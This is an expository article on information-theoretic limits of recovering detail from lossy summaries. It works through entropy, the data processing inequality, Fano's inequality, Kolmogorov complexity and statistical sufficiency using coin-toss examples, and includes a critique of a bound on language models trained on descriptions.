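# Information-theoretic limits on recovering detail from a lossy summary

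## What a lossy summary is and how loss is measured

A lossy summary is a description that is the same for at least two of the things it might describe. For example, many different lists of marks have the same average, so someone who knows only a school class's average mark cannot tell which list it came from. Information theory, the mathematics of how much one thing reveals about another, sets exact limits on what anyone can work out from such a summary. Claude Shannon founded the field in 1948 to deal with telegraph and telephone signals, but its limits apply equally to a compressed photograph or the minutes of a meeting. People have also used them in the debate over how much an agent can report about its own internal state.

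### Sources, summaries and fibres

The *source* is the full object, such as a record, an image or an internal state. The *summary* is whatever someone computes from the source and keeps for when the source is unavailable. A *question* is a function of the source whose value someone wants to know, such as whether anyone in the class failed. A *reader* is any person, program or model that answers questions from the summary. To *recover* an answer, a reader must use only the summary and stated background knowledge to give an answer that is right for every source consistent with them, so a lucky guess does not count.

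In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Shannon (1948) treated a message as one choice from the set of messages the sender might have chosen. The same view suits summaries, which are useful because they rule out possible sources. Mathematicians call the set of all sources that give the same summary a *fibre*. If each source gives only one summary, each source belongs to only one fibre, so the fibres divide the possible sources into separate groups. A reader who has the summary knows which fibre contains the source, but has only prior knowledge for choosing among the sources in that fibre, because they would all have produced the same summary.

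Projection, rounding and averaging all do this kind of sorting. A floor plan is a projection that records where a lamp hangs but not its height, so the fibre of one spot on the plan is a vertical line from floor to ceiling. Rounding to the nearest whole number puts everything from 2.5 up to 3.5 into the fibre of 3. Averaging two pupils' marks puts 60 and 60, 50 and 70, and 20 and 100 into the fibre of 60.

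The fibre of a written abstract is the set of all documents that its writer would have condensed into those same words. Nobody could list them all, but it is often easy to find two. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) considers a history in which a person, H, sent a question and a model inferred H's motive. A prose summary can merge these two facts and still read fluently, leaving the reader unable to separate what H did from what the model supposed.

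Some changes of form lose no information. Shannon observed that a receiver can, in principle, undo a fixed distortion of a signal when no two transmitted signals produce the same received signal. Writing 1 for heads and 0 for tails also loses nothing, because each fibre, the set of originals that produce a given result, has only one member. A summary is *lossy* when its fibre has two or more members.

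### Three coin tosses

If you toss a fair coin three times and keep only the number of heads, the eight possible sequences, each with probability 1/8, fall into four fibres, one for each number of heads.

| Number of heads (summary) | Sequences that give it (fibre) | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | TTT | 1/8 |
| 1 | HTT, THT, TTH | 3/8 |
| 2 | HHT, HTH, THH | 3/8 |
| 3 | HHH | 1/8 |

A count of 1 or 2 heads is lossy, but a count of 0 or 3 leaves only one possible sequence, so the reader knows how every toss came out. The overall loss from counting heads therefore has to be an average over the four possible counts, and calculating it requires a measure of uncertainty.

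### Counting the loss in bits

The usual measure is Shannon's *entropy*, the average uncertainty about which possibility is the actual one. *Entropic measures of quantum information* (2026) builds it up from the *surprisal* of a single outcome. An outcome of probability $p$ has surprisal $\log_2(1/p)$, so rare outcomes score high, and the surprisals of independent outcomes add up. Entropy is the expected surprisal:

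$$H(X) = \sum_x p(x)\log_2\frac{1}{p(x)}$$

Entropy is measured in bits when logarithms are taken to base 2. If there are $2^k$ equally likely cases, the entropy is $k$ bits. *The Okinawa Lectures on Entropy* (2026) explain that $k$ is also the smallest number of yes-or-no questions guaranteed to identify the case. The eight coin sequences have an entropy of 3 bits, and asking "was this toss heads?" for each of the three tosses identifies the sequence.

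The number of heads, which we may call $S$, has four possible values. Four equally likely values would carry 2 bits. These are unequal, and the sum comes out a little lower:

$$H(S) = 2\cdot\tfrac{1}{8}\log_2 8 + 2\cdot\tfrac{3}{8}\log_2\tfrac{8}{3} \approx 1.81 \text{ bits}$$

*Conditional entropy*, written $H(X|S)$, is the average uncertainty that remains about the source once one knows the summary. Witten (2018), in *A Mini-Introduction To Information Theory*, introduces it with a bad telephone line. Alice sends letters, Bob hears something that may differ from what she sent, and for each thing he hears there is some uncertainty left about her letter. Averaging this remainder over everything Bob might hear gives the conditional entropy:

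$$H(X|S) = \sum_s p(s)\,H(X|S=s)$$

In the coin example, a count of 0 or 3 leaves no uncertainty. A count of 1 or 2, which happens three times in four, leaves three equally likely sequences, or $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits of uncertainty. The loss is the average uncertainty, $0.75 \times 1.58$, or about 1.19 bits.

*Mutual information* is the average number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

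$$I(X;S) = H(X) - H(X|S) \approx 3 - 1.19 = 1.81 \text{ bits}$$

Shannon used this difference as the rate at which a noisy channel transmits information, and described the conditional entropy he subtracted as the information missing from the received signal. The value 1.81 is also the entropy of the count, because the sequence of tosses determines the number of heads. Whenever the source determines the summary in this way, the loss is $H(X) - H(S)$. Baez, Fritz and Leinster (2011), in *A Characterization of Entropy in Terms of Information Loss*, call this difference the information loss of a function and show that it equals the conditional entropy of the source given the summary. It is never negative, which *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) connects with the idea that a deterministic process cannot create new information.

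Baez and colleagues give a good reason for measuring loss as a difference of entropies. They require that the losses of successive stages add up, that the loss of a process chosen at random be the weighted average of the candidates' losses, and that a slight change in a process change its loss only slightly. Only the difference of entropies satisfies all three conditions, apart from the choice of unit. The coins illustrate the first condition. Reducing the 3-bit sequence to the count loses about 1.19 bits, and reducing the count to whether heads outnumbered tails, which carries 1 bit, loses about 0.81 more. The total is 2 bits, the same as the loss from going straight from the sequence to the 1-bit fact.

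### Why the fibres alone do not fix the loss

*On the Information Loss in Memoryless Systems* (2011) bounds the loss at a given output by the logarithm of the size of its fibre, the number of inputs that lead to it. A fibre of three sequences can therefore lose at most $\log_2 3$ bits. The actual loss depends on the probabilities of the inputs. Baez and colleagues give the example of a function that sends two points, *a* and *b*, to a single point. If *a* and *b* are equally likely, the function loses one bit. If *a* is certain, the same function loses nothing, because the input is already known to be *a*.

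Coins show the same effect less starkly. *A Didactic Journey from Statistical Physics to Thermodynamics* (2024) replaces the fair coin with one that lands heads 95% of the time, and the entropy of three tosses drops from 3 bits to 0.86. The table of fibres doesn't change, but about 86% of runs now give three heads, a count that determines the sequence exactly, so the average loss from counting falls to roughly 0.23 bits. Entropy in this sense depends on what an observer knows, as *Entropic measures of quantum information* states explicitly. Someone who watched the coins land has no uncertainty about them, even if someone who didn't watch does.

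A summary may also be partly random, in which case subtracting entropies does not measure the loss. Shannon's example is a line that carries 1,000 binary digits a second, with zeros and ones equally likely, and garbles 1 digit in 100. The digits sent and the digits received both have an entropy of 1 bit each, so subtraction wrongly gives a loss of zero. Conditional entropy gives a loss of 0.081 bits per digit, or 81 bits a second. This is more than the 10 digits garbled each second because the recipient does not know which ones are wrong. *The information loss of a stochastic map* (2021) applies the simpler subtraction rule to such cases by treating the source and the random output together as one enlarged source, then calculating the loss from keeping only the output. The fibres can now overlap, since a received 0 may have been sent as a 0 or a 1.

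All these numbers are finite when the list of possibilities is finite. If a quantity can take any value on a continuous scale, the loss can be infinite, and *Information Measures for Deterministic Input-Output Systems* (2013) gives a condition under which it is. For example, rounding such a quantity to a whole number discards infinitely many decimal places. The infinite figure is correct, but it is little help to someone who only needs the first decimal place.

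### Four questions put to one summary

Losing 1.19 bits affects some questions about the three tosses more than others. For each of four questions, the table gives the best average success rate a reader can reach, first with no summary and then with the number of heads, along with the uncertainty that remains about the answer.

| Question | Success without the count | Success with the count | Bits still missing |
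|---|---|---|---|
| Did heads outnumber tails? | 50% | 100% | 0 |
| Was the number of heads odd or even? | 50% | 100% | 0 |
| How did the first toss land? | 50% | 75% | 0.69 |
| What was the whole sequence? | 12.5% | 50% | 1.19 |

A reader who knows the head count can answer both the majority question and the odd-or-even question, because neither answer varies within a fibre. Statisticians call a summary *sufficient* for such a question. The two answers together also determine the count. For instance, an even number of heads with a tails majority must be 0, and an odd number with a heads majority must be 3. The head count therefore contains exactly the same information as the two answers together.

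The first toss varies among the sequences with one head and among those with two. Two of the three sequences with one head begin with tails, so the reader should guess tails and will be right two times in three. With two heads, the best guess is heads, which is right equally often. A count of 0 or 3 determines the first toss. These counts occur a quarter of the time, so the reader guesses the first toss correctly 75% of the time overall. To guess the whole sequence, the reader must pick one of three possibilities when the count is 1 or 2, which lowers the overall success rate to 50%.

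These percentages should be compared with the column beside them. Shannon gave the example of a line so noisy that the received digits have no connection with the transmitted ones. About half the digits are still correct by chance, and flipping a coin at the receiving end would do just as well. For the first toss, the 75% should therefore be compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The toss starts with 1 bit of uncertainty, and 0.69 bits remain once the count is known, so the count supplies only 0.31 bits.

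An exam question in the University of Cambridge's *Computer Science Tripos Part II* (2025) shows how much this figure depends on the set-up. A player flips a fair coin, flips once more after heads or twice more after tails, and reveals only the total number of heads. The total carries about 0.16 bits about the first flip, half as much as in the three-toss game. A player who starts with heads has one fewer flip left to add to the total, which makes the first flip harder to infer. The most common total, one head, is equally likely after either first flip.

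For written documents, a cruder measure may be more practical than bits. *Document Understanding, Measurement, and Manipulation Using Category Theory* (2025) proposes taking the set of questions a document can answer and measuring distortion as the share that its summary cannot help answer. If "answer" means recover, the head count fails on two of the four questions above, so its distortion is 50%. This score is easy to understand, but it depends heavily on the list of questions, and the same head count would do much worse if the list asked about each toss separately.

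### A chain of dependence

In each of these cases the reader's answer depends on the source only through the summary, which can be written as source → summary → answer. *Towards a Unification of Logic and Information Theory* (2023) defines three quantities $A \to B \to C$ as a *Markov chain* if $A$ and $C$ are statistically independent given $B$. For the coins, this means that a person who already has the count learns nothing more about the sequence from hearing the reader's guess. This still holds if the reader flips a private coin to break ties, but not if the reader peeks at the first toss, because the answer then depends on the source directly as well as through the summary.

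In many applications, the arrows follow a sequence of events. *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026), which deals with memory systems for AI, uses $X$ for an original text, $Z = g(X)$ for the compressed version that a system stores, and $A$ for the answer to a future question. But the definition of a Markov chain involves only probabilities, not time. It is also symmetric: if $A$ is independent of $C$ given $B$, then $C$ is independent of $A$ given $B$. Suppose the three coins lie on a table behind a screen, and a helper who can see them calls out "two heads" to someone on the other side. The full sequence is still on the table, but the listener can only narrow it down to three possibilities.

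## Why a discarded distinction cannot be recovered

Someone who is told only that three coin tosses produced two heads cannot work out how the first toss landed, because HHT and THH both fit that description and differ on the first toss. The same reasoning applies whenever two sources produce the same summary but give different answers to a question. The summary alone cannot settle which answer is right. This argument doesn't use probabilities or assume anything about the reader's ability.

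### The two-source argument

The argument has three premises:

1. The reader's answer depends on the source only through the summary. Anything else the reader knows would be the same whichever source were the actual one.
2. Two sources give the same summary, but the question has a different correct answer for each.
3. Nothing the reader knows rules out either source.

Suppose three coins show HHT, and a listener who hears only "two heads" has to say how the first coin landed. If the coins had shown THH, she would have heard the same words and, using the same method, given the same answer. The first coin is heads in HHT and tails in THH, so her answer is wrong for at least one of them. A method recovers the first coin only if it is right for every sequence consistent with the summary, so no method can recover it.

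The listener's method could be a lookup table or a century of computation, because the argument requires only that the method give the same output for the same input. The conclusion can fail only if a premise is false. For example, a glimpse of the first coin would give the listener information that didn't come from the summary, and knowing that this coin has heads on both sides would rule out THH.

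One pair of possible sources with the same summary but different answers is enough to make the answer unrecoverable. If there is no such pair, all possible sources with the same summary share one answer, and a table with one entry per summary would recover it.

### Why random answers do not help

A listener who answers at random can give different answers to the same summary. Suppose she says the first coin is "heads" with probability $r$ and "tails" otherwise. Her error rate is $1-r$ if the coins show HHT and $r$ if they show THH. These rates add up to 1 whatever $r$ is, so at least one of them is 50% or more. With $r = 1/2$, both are exactly 50%.

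The worst-case error rate rises with the number of possible answers. If the listener has to name the whole sequence, her chances of being right for HHT, HTH and THH add up to at most 1, so for at least one of them she will be wrong at least two-thirds of the time.

Statisticians know the two-source version as Le Cam's two-point method, and they also use it for summaries that are partly random. They measure how well a summary separates two sources by the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sources give to any set of summaries. The distance is 0 if both sources produce every summary equally often, and 1 if no summary could come from both. *Empirical Bayes for correlated Gaussian sequence model* (2026) uses the standard bound, in which $e_0$ and $e_1$ are the reader's error rates for the two sources and $TV$ is the distance:

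$$\max(e_0,e_1)\ \ge\ \frac{1-TV}{2}$$

Two sources with identical summaries have a distance of 0, so the bound is the 50% found above. On Shannon's noisy line, which garbles 1 digit in 100, a received 0 has probability 0.99 if the sender sent 0 and 0.01 if the sender sent 1. The distance is 0.98 and the bound is 1%, which a reader can achieve by trusting every digit received. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023) concludes that every test between two distributions has a positive chance of error unless they have essentially no outcomes in common. So when the summary is random, some chance of error is unavoidable even if the two sources give the same summary only some of the time.

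Accepting an approximate answer does not remove the problem either. *Sample complexity of weak-signal latent-variable models* (2026) describes the two-point method for estimates, which starts from two values that are far apart but produce nearly indistinguishable observations. An estimator that came close to the truth in both cases could tell them apart, which is impossible, so no such estimator exists. In the example of the pupils' marks, 60 and 60 have the same average as 20 and 100, but the top mark is 60 in one case and 100 in the other. Any estimate of the top mark from the average alone is at least 20 marks out for one of these pairs, and an estimate of 80 is 20 marks out for both.

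### The data processing inequality

The two-source argument establishes that some error is unavoidable, but it does not measure how much information reaches the answer. The *data processing inequality* gives an upper limit. If a source $X$, a summary $S$ and an answer $A$ form a Markov chain $X \to S \to A$, then

$$I(X;A)\le I(X;S)$$

In other words, an answer computed from the summary alone carries no more information about the source than the summary does.

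The proof compares two ways of counting what the summary and the answer reveal together. It uses *conditional mutual information*, written $I(X;A|S)$, which is the average number of bits that $A$ adds about $X$ for someone who already knows $S$. By the *chain rule*, the information in a pair is the information in one member plus whatever the other adds. One can start with either member:

$$I(X;S,A)=I(X;S)+I(X;A|S)$$

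$$I(X;S,A)=I(X;A)+I(X;S|A)$$

In a Markov chain, the answer adds nothing about the source for someone who has the summary, so $I(X;A|S)=0$. Setting the two right-hand sides equal gives

$$I(X;S)=I(X;A)+I(X;S|A)$$

The inequality follows because the last term cannot be negative, which lecture notes from the Indian Institute of Science prove along with the chain rule. Xie's *Data-processing, Fano* gives the same proof and the condition for equality. The two sides are equal exactly when $I(X;S|A)=0$, meaning that someone who has the answer would learn nothing more about the source from the summary.

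If a reader knows the number of heads but reports only whether heads outnumbered tails, the report loses 0.81 bits of information. The term $I(X;S|A)$ measures this loss, which is how much someone who has only the report could still learn from the count.

Now suppose the reader writes down a complete sequence instead: TTT for no heads, HTT for one, HHT for two and HHH for three. The result looks like a record of three tosses, which would carry 3 bits, but it carries only 1.81 bits, the same as the count, because it gives the count and nothing more about the real tosses. The amount of detail in an answer is therefore a poor guide to how much it reveals about the source.

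The inequality also applies to a single question. If $Q$ is the correct answer to a question about the source, then $I(Q;A)\le I(Q;S)$. The count carries only 0.31 bits about the first toss, so no reply based on it can carry more. Bun (2019), in *Introduction to Information Complexity*, notes that the result also covers randomised processing, provided the randomness is independent of everything else.

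Further processing cannot reverse the loss. Xie writes that "no clever manipulation of the data can improve inference." If someone writes minutes from a recording and someone else writes a headline from the minutes, the headline carries no more information about the recording than the minutes do.

### Bayes error

Someone who relies on a reader's answers usually wants to know how often they will be wrong. The lowest error rate that any reader can achieve is the *Bayes error*. The best strategy is to choose the answer with the highest *posterior probability*, which is its probability once the reader has seen the summary. *Bayesian Error Based Sequences of Mutual Information Bounds* (2014) defines the minimum error as 1 minus the success rate of this strategy. Averaged over the possible summaries, it is

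$$P_B = 1-\sum_s p(s)\max_a p(a|s)$$

When the summary is the number of heads, the Bayes error is 25% for the first toss and 50% for the whole sequence, consistent with the best success rates of 75% and 50% given earlier.

The Bayes error is zero exactly when the conditional entropy $H(Q|S)$ is zero. Both are averages of nonnegative terms, one for each possible summary, so each average is zero only if the term for every summary that can occur is zero. For a given summary, the terms are the chance of error and the entropy of the answer, and both are zero exactly when one answer has probability 1.

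If two sources with different answers share a summary and both have nonzero probability, then the Bayes error and the conditional entropy are both greater than zero.

Away from zero, the same number of missing bits can go with different error rates. Three ways of passing on the result of one fair toss all leave about 0.69 bits missing:

- A noisy line that garbles the result 18.4% of the time has a Bayes error of 18.4%.
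- The number of heads in three tosses, used to infer the first, has a Bayes error of 25%.
- A messenger who reports the result correctly 31% of the time, and otherwise stays silent, has a Bayes error of about 34%.

The recipient has the same moderate doubt every time when the message comes over the noisy line. With the messenger, the recipient is either certain or completely unsure, and guesses wrong half the time when completely unsure.

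### Fano's inequality

Robert Fano, who taught information theory at MIT in the early 1950s, found a lower bound on the error rate that depends only on the missing bits and the number of possible answers. Let $m$ be the number of possible answers and $P_e$ the reader's error rate. Let $h(P_e)$ be the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability $P_e$, which is at most 1 bit. *Fano's inequality* is

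$$H(Q|S)\le h(P_e)+P_e\log_2(m-1)$$

Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, explain the inequality by imagining that someone has the reader's guess and wants the correct answer. Learning whether the guess is right resolves at most $h(P_e)$ bits of uncertainty. If it is right, no uncertainty remains. If it is wrong, which happens with probability $P_e$, $m-1$ candidates remain, and choosing among them takes at most $\log_2(m-1)$ bits. The right-hand side is therefore at least $H(Q|A)$, the uncertainty that remains once the guess is known. By the data processing inequality, $H(Q|A)$ is at least $H(Q|S)$, the uncertainty that remains given the summary.

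The eight possible sequences of three tosses give $m=8$, and the count leaves 1.19 bits missing. The smallest error rate that satisfies

$$1.19\le h(P_e)+P_e\log_2 7$$

is about 0.18. For the first toss, $m=2$ and the last term disappears, because $\log_2 1=0$. The condition becomes $0.69\le h(P_e)$, which again gives about 0.18. Both bounds are correct, but the true minimum is well above the bound for the whole sequence.

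| | Whole sequence | First toss |
|---|---|---|
| Bits missing | 1.19 | 0.69 |
| Fano's bound on the error rate | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Fano's bound applied to each fibre, then averaged | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Bayes error | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The third row shows where the gap comes from. The fibres for 0 and 3 heads leave no uncertainty, while those for 1 and 2 heads leave a lot, and the ordinary calculation averages their uncertainty before bounding the error. Scarlett and Cevher also give a version that conditions on another variable, for which the count is the natural choice here. Each uncertain fibre contains three equally likely sequences, so the full inequality gives an error rate of at least 2/3 in those fibres. A sequence falls in one of them with probability 3/4, so the average error rate is at least 50%. For the first toss, the same calculation gives a minimum of 1/3 in each uncertain fibre and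 25% overall.

Xie points out that these are exact because Fano's inequality becomes an equality when all the wrong answers are equally likely. For two-answer questions, *Analytical Bounds between Entropy and Error Probability in Binary Classifications* (Hu and Xing, 2012) confirms that the conditional entropy alone cannot give a better lower bound. The noisy line above, with its 18.4% error, lies exactly on this bound. The Bayes error for a two-answer question is also at most half the number of missing bits, which gives the 34% for the mostly silent messenger. Hu and Xing tighten an older upper bound by using the initial probability of the less likely answer. *Arimoto-Rényi Conditional Entropy and Bayesian M-ary Hypothesis Testing* (2017) lists many other upper and lower bounds.

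Fano's inequality is useful when a summary is too noisy or complicated for someone to calculate the Bayes error directly. Scarlett and Cevher discuss an application to *group testing*, in which a laboratory pools samples and tests each pool for infection. Suppose 2 of 100 samples are infected. There are 4,950 possible pairs, and if they are all equally likely, identifying the right one takes about 12.3 bits. Each yes-or-no result supplies at most 1 bit.

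For a 99% success rate, the simplified form of Fano's inequality requires at least 12 tests. Simple counting gives a slightly stronger limit of at least 13, because 12 tests have only 4,096 possible sets of results, fewer than the number of pairs. If each result is instead wrong 5% of the time at random, any pair could produce any set of results, and this kind of counting no longer gives a useful limit. Each result then carries at most about 0.71 bits. If the laboratory plans all its pools in advance, Fano's inequality now requires at least 16 tests, whichever pools the laboratory chooses and however it analyses the results.

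### A bound for models trained on descriptions

Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild (2026), in *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning*, apply the same mathematics to language models. They argue that a model trained on written descriptions of a numerical record, such as an insurer's claims or a hospital's test results, cannot recover what the descriptions left out. Suppose an analyst condenses a table of claims into the statement that losses developed adversely. From that statement, a reader can tell whether the development was adverse but cannot answer questions about the individual figures. Vandeventer and colleagues therefore define a description's fidelity relative to a set of questions. A description is faithful to a question if it leaves zero bits of the answer missing.

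Their Proposition 1 concerns a question with $m$ possible answers, for which the description leaves $\eta$ bits missing. The model may use any method, including internal randomness that is independent of the record. Its error rate then satisfies

$$P_e\ge\frac{\eta-1}{\log_2(m-1)}$$

The proof combines the data processing inequality with Fano's inequality, replaces $h(P_e)$ with its maximum of 1 bit, and rearranges. The bound has no term for the number of model parameters, the amount of training text or the computing time. Vandeventer and colleagues use this to answer the objection that larger models will solve the problem. They are right that, for a fixed description and question, the same bound applies to models of every size.

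Replacing $h(P_e)$ with 1 makes the bound much weaker. If one bit or less is missing, the numerator is zero or negative, and the bound excludes no error rate. This is always the case for a yes-or-no question, which cannot have more than one bit missing. The denominator for such a question is also $\log_2 1 = 0$, so the formula is undefined, although Vandeventer and colleagues state the proposition for $m\ge2$. The proposition therefore gives no limit for any yes-or-no question, including the first coin toss, where the Bayes error is 25%.

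Scarlett and Cevher warn that their own simplified formula has this problem, and recommend the full inequality for two-answer questions. If half a bit is missing from the answer to a yes-or-no question, the full inequality gives an error rate of at least 11%. It also gives a higher minimum when there are many possible answers. With 1,000 possible answers and 1.5 bits missing, the simplified formula gives a minimum error rate of 5%, while the full inequality gives about 10%.

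The proposition's central claim still holds after this correction, and in a stronger form. Vandeventer and colleagues conclude that no model can answer with certainty if more than one bit is missing. Their conclusion also holds more generally, for every $\eta$ above zero, because the Bayes error is above zero whenever any uncertainty remains.

The harder problem in practice is finding out how large $\eta$ is. The "description" in the proof must include everything the model receives that depends on the record. A collection of training texts may describe the same record many times, or even contain the original table, and each addition could reduce $\eta$. Vandeventer and colleagues accept that a model with the record in its prompt sees the data itself. They object to relying on this for other reasons, for example that many real records are too large to fit in a prompt. They leave it to future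 research to measure how much common kinds of summary lose.

They also cite experiments in which some people described wines in words and others tried to match the descriptions to the wines. They adopt the interpretation that the matchers often did little better than chance, and experienced tasters did no better than novices, because the descriptions had already lost the relevant detail. But poor matching doesn't by itself show where the loss occurred. The Bayes error is the error rate of the best possible reader, and these matchers may have missed information that the words contained.

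All three authors disclose that they are affiliated with Duo Dimensio, a company that develops the kind of system the paper recommends, which learns directly from numerical records and uses a language model only as an interface. This interest is a reason for caution about their recommendation, but the proof is short and anyone can check it.

### Doing without probabilities

Entropy, Bayes error and Fano's inequality all require a probability for each possible source. These probabilities are easy to assign for fair coins, but it is less clear how to assign them to a particular novel or a particular patient's history. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008) recount in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* that the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov made this objection. He accepted that a probabilistic measure suits a stream of congratulatory telegrams, but he did not see how to use it to measure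 the information in a novel, or in a translation of the novel relative to the original.

The two-source argument avoids the objection because it requires only that both sources be possible. If their summaries are identical, every reader has an error rate of at least 50% for at least one of them, whatever their probabilities. However, this bound describes only the worst case, and the source with that error rate might almost never occur.

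Kolmogorov's own solution was to measure the information in a single object. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string, written $K(x)$, is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that prints $x$ and then stops. A million zeros have low complexity because a short program can print them, while a million fair coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity because no program much shorter than the list can print them. Kolmogorov complexity can be much larger than entropy. If a sender always chooses one of two novels, the choice has an entropy of at most 1 bit, but a program that prints either novel from scratch may need millions of bits.

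The information that one string gives about another is the amount by which it shortens the program needed to print the other. For a summary $s$ and a source $x$, Grünwald and Vitányi define it as

$$I(s:x)=K(x)-K(x|s^*)$$

Here $s^*$ is the shortest program for the summary, and $K(x|s^*)$ is the length of the shortest program that prints the source when it has $s^*$ as input. If a program $q$ computes an answer $a$ from the summary, then

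$$I(a:x)\le I(s:x)+K(q)+c$$

where $c$ is a constant that does not depend on the strings. Leonid Levin was the first to notice that a rule of this kind holds for individual strings. *Algorithmic Statistics* and Grünwald and Vitányi both prove it by way of a triangle inequality. One way to get from the summary to the source is to run $q$ to obtain the answer, then run the shortest program that turns the answer into the source. The direct route from the summary cannot be longer than this detour, apart from the constant. Subtracting the lengths of both routes from $K(x)$ gives the result. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) presents the same rule as the counterpart of Shannon's data processing inequality.

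The term $K(q)$, which has no equivalent in Shannon's version, accounts for information about the source that comes from the program itself. A program could contain a complete copy of the source and print it whatever summary it received. The inequality therefore adds the length of the program to the limit. This addition hardly matters when the program is short and the record is long, but if the program is longer than the record, the inequality may exclude nothing, because the program has room for the whole record. In Shannon's version, the reader's method is fixed and any randomness is independent of the source, so a hidden copy of the actual source would break the Markov chain.

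Here too, randomness helps only by luck. Grünwald and Vitányi show that the probability of gaining $d$ bits of information through random processing is at most a constant times $2^{-d}$. For example, a program that tosses 20 fair coins has about one chance in a million of printing 20 missing binary digits correctly. They also show that Kolmogorov's measure, averaged over many cases, agrees with Shannon's mutual information, up to a term that depends on how complicated the probability distribution is.

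Kolmogorov's version has practical drawbacks. No program can calculate the complexity of every string, and the constant in the inequality depends on the programming language. For three coin tosses, the constant could easily exceed the 3 bits in the sequence, so the inequality is informative only for much longer records.

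## When a summary keeps everything a question needs

The limits on recovery apply only to what a summary leaves out, and many questions do not depend on that. The number of heads in three tosses is *sufficient* for determining whether heads or tails came up more often, because all sequences with the same number of heads give the same answer. Statisticians also use the word for questions that the full source does not settle, such as whether the coin is fair, and these need a different definition.

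### Questions about what produced the source

Suppose a reader wants to know the coin's bias, the probability $\theta$ that it lands heads. The full sequence provides evidence about the bias but doesn't determine it, because a fair coin and a loaded coin can both produce HHT. A summary keeps everything this question needs if it preserves all of that evidence.

The statistician Ronald Fisher introduced this test. In *On the Mathematical Foundations of Theoretical Statistics* (1922), he described the purpose of statistics as the reduction of data, which means replacing a mass of figures with a few that hold as much of the relevant information as possible. He considered information relevant if it helps to estimate the *parameters*, the unknown numbers that describe the population behind the data. According to *The Revolutionary Paper, 1922* (2007), he introduced sufficiency through an important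 example before he published the general theory.

Fisher traced the idea to work on measurements that follow the normal distribution, or bell curve. One can estimate their spread from the average size of their deviations from the mean, or from the average of the squared deviations. The first method needs 14% more observations to be as accurate as the second. Fisher had proved that the average squared deviation contains all the information the sample has about the spread, so also knowing the average size of the deviations adds nothing.

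A summary $T$ is sufficient for a parameter $\theta$ when the distribution of the source, given the summary, is the same for every value of $\theta$. *A New Look at the Classical Estimation Problem* (2026) connects sufficiency to *Fisher information*, a measure of how precisely one can estimate $\theta$ from data. A summary never has more Fisher information than the full data, and it has as much as the full data at every value of $\theta$ exactly when it is sufficient.

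The three tosses meet Fisher's condition. If the tosses are independent, each sequence with two heads has probability $\theta^2(1-\theta)$. There are three such sequences, so once the reader knows the count, each has probability 1/3, whatever the bias. The order of the tosses therefore gives no further evidence about the bias. If the reader drew one of the three sequences at random, it would be as informative about the bias as the real sequence, but it would not help the reader find out how the real first toss landed.

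*Summary Statistics in Approximate Bayesian Computation* (2015) gives an equivalent test for models with a finite number of parameters. The summary must lead to the same updated probabilities as the full data, whatever probabilities the reader starts with. Suppose a bag holds a fair coin and a coin that lands heads three times in four, and someone picks one at random. The sequence HHT has probability 1/8 with the fair coin and 9/64 with the loaded one, so seeing it should raise the reader's probability for the loaded coin from 50% to 53%. A count of two heads in three tosses is three times as probable as HHT with either coin, so it also leads to 53%. The data processing inequality becomes an equality here, because the count carries as much information about the bias as the sequence does.

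### The factorisation criterion

Fisher admitted that his definition was no direct help in finding a sufficient summary, because one must already have a candidate and then compare it with infinitely many others. The *factorisation criterion* makes the check much easier. *Laws of thermodynamics for exponential families* (2025) traces it to work by Jerzy Neyman in 1935 and credits Paul Halmos and Leonard Savage with showing in 1949 how general it is. A summary $T$ is sufficient for $\theta$ exactly when one can write the probability of each source $x$ as a product:

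$$p_\theta(x)=g_\theta(T(x))\,h(x)$$

The factor $g$ may depend on the summary and $\theta$, and $h$ on any detail of the source but not on $\theta$. All the sources in a fibre therefore have the same $g$, which cancels in the ratio of any two of their probabilities. That ratio depends only on $h$, so it is the same for every $\theta$, as Fisher's condition requires.

For three independent tosses with $s$ heads,

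$$p_\theta(x)=\theta^s(1-\theta)^{3-s}$$

This has the right form, with $h(x)=1$, because it depends on the sequence only through $s$. The number of heads is therefore sufficient for the bias, and the same calculation works for any number of tosses.

A summary can be sufficient even when the sources that share it are not equally likely. *Version-Robust Methods for Identifying Minimal Sufficient Statistics* (Cavalcante and Patriota, 2026) uses a model with four outcomes whose probabilities are $\theta/3$, $2\theta/3$, $(1-\theta)/3$ and $2(1-\theta)/3$. Outcome 2 is twice as likely as outcome 1 whatever the value of $\theta$, so once we know that one of the two occurred, learning which one gives no further evidence about $\theta$. The same is true of outcomes 3 and 4. A summary that records only which pair the outcome belongs to is therefore sufficient for $\theta$.

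### When each toss depends on the one before

The calculation for the coin assumed independent tosses. Suppose instead that the first toss is fair and that each later toss repeats the previous result with an unknown probability $r$. HHT contains one repeat and one change, while HTH contains two changes:

$$P(\text{HHT})=\tfrac12\,r(1-r)\qquad P(\text{HTH})=\tfrac12\,(1-r)^2$$

HHT and HTH both have two heads, but the ratio of their probabilities is now $r/(1-r)$. If $r$ is 0.9, HHT is nine times as likely as HTH. If $r$ is 0.1, HTH is nine times as likely as HHT. The order of the tosses is strong evidence about $r$, and the count discards it. Given two heads, the probability of HTH is 5% when $r$ is 0.9 and 82% when $r$ is 0.1, so the count does not meet Fisher's condition.

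The number of repeats is a sufficient summary in this model, because every sequence with $k$ repeats has probability $\tfrac12 r^k(1-r)^{2-k}$. It would be a poor summary of independent tosses, because HHH and TTT both contain two repeats but suggest opposite biases.

A more flexible model could give heads one unknown probability after a head and another after a tail. The summary then has to count how often each of the pairs HH, HT, TH and TT occurs in consecutive tosses. For a thousand tosses, these four counts replace the whole record. For three tosses, the summary compresses almost nothing, because HTH and THT are the only two sequences with the same counts.

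Fisher gave an example of how much the model matters. Suppose someone draws lines in random directions through a fixed point and records where each line crosses a straight wall one metre away. The crossings cluster around the spot on the wall nearest the point, and the task is to estimate where that spot is. The average of 100 crossings is no more accurate than a single crossing, because a few lines run almost parallel to the wall and hit it extremely far away. The median is much more accurate. But for normally distributed measurements with a known spread, the average is sufficient for the centre.

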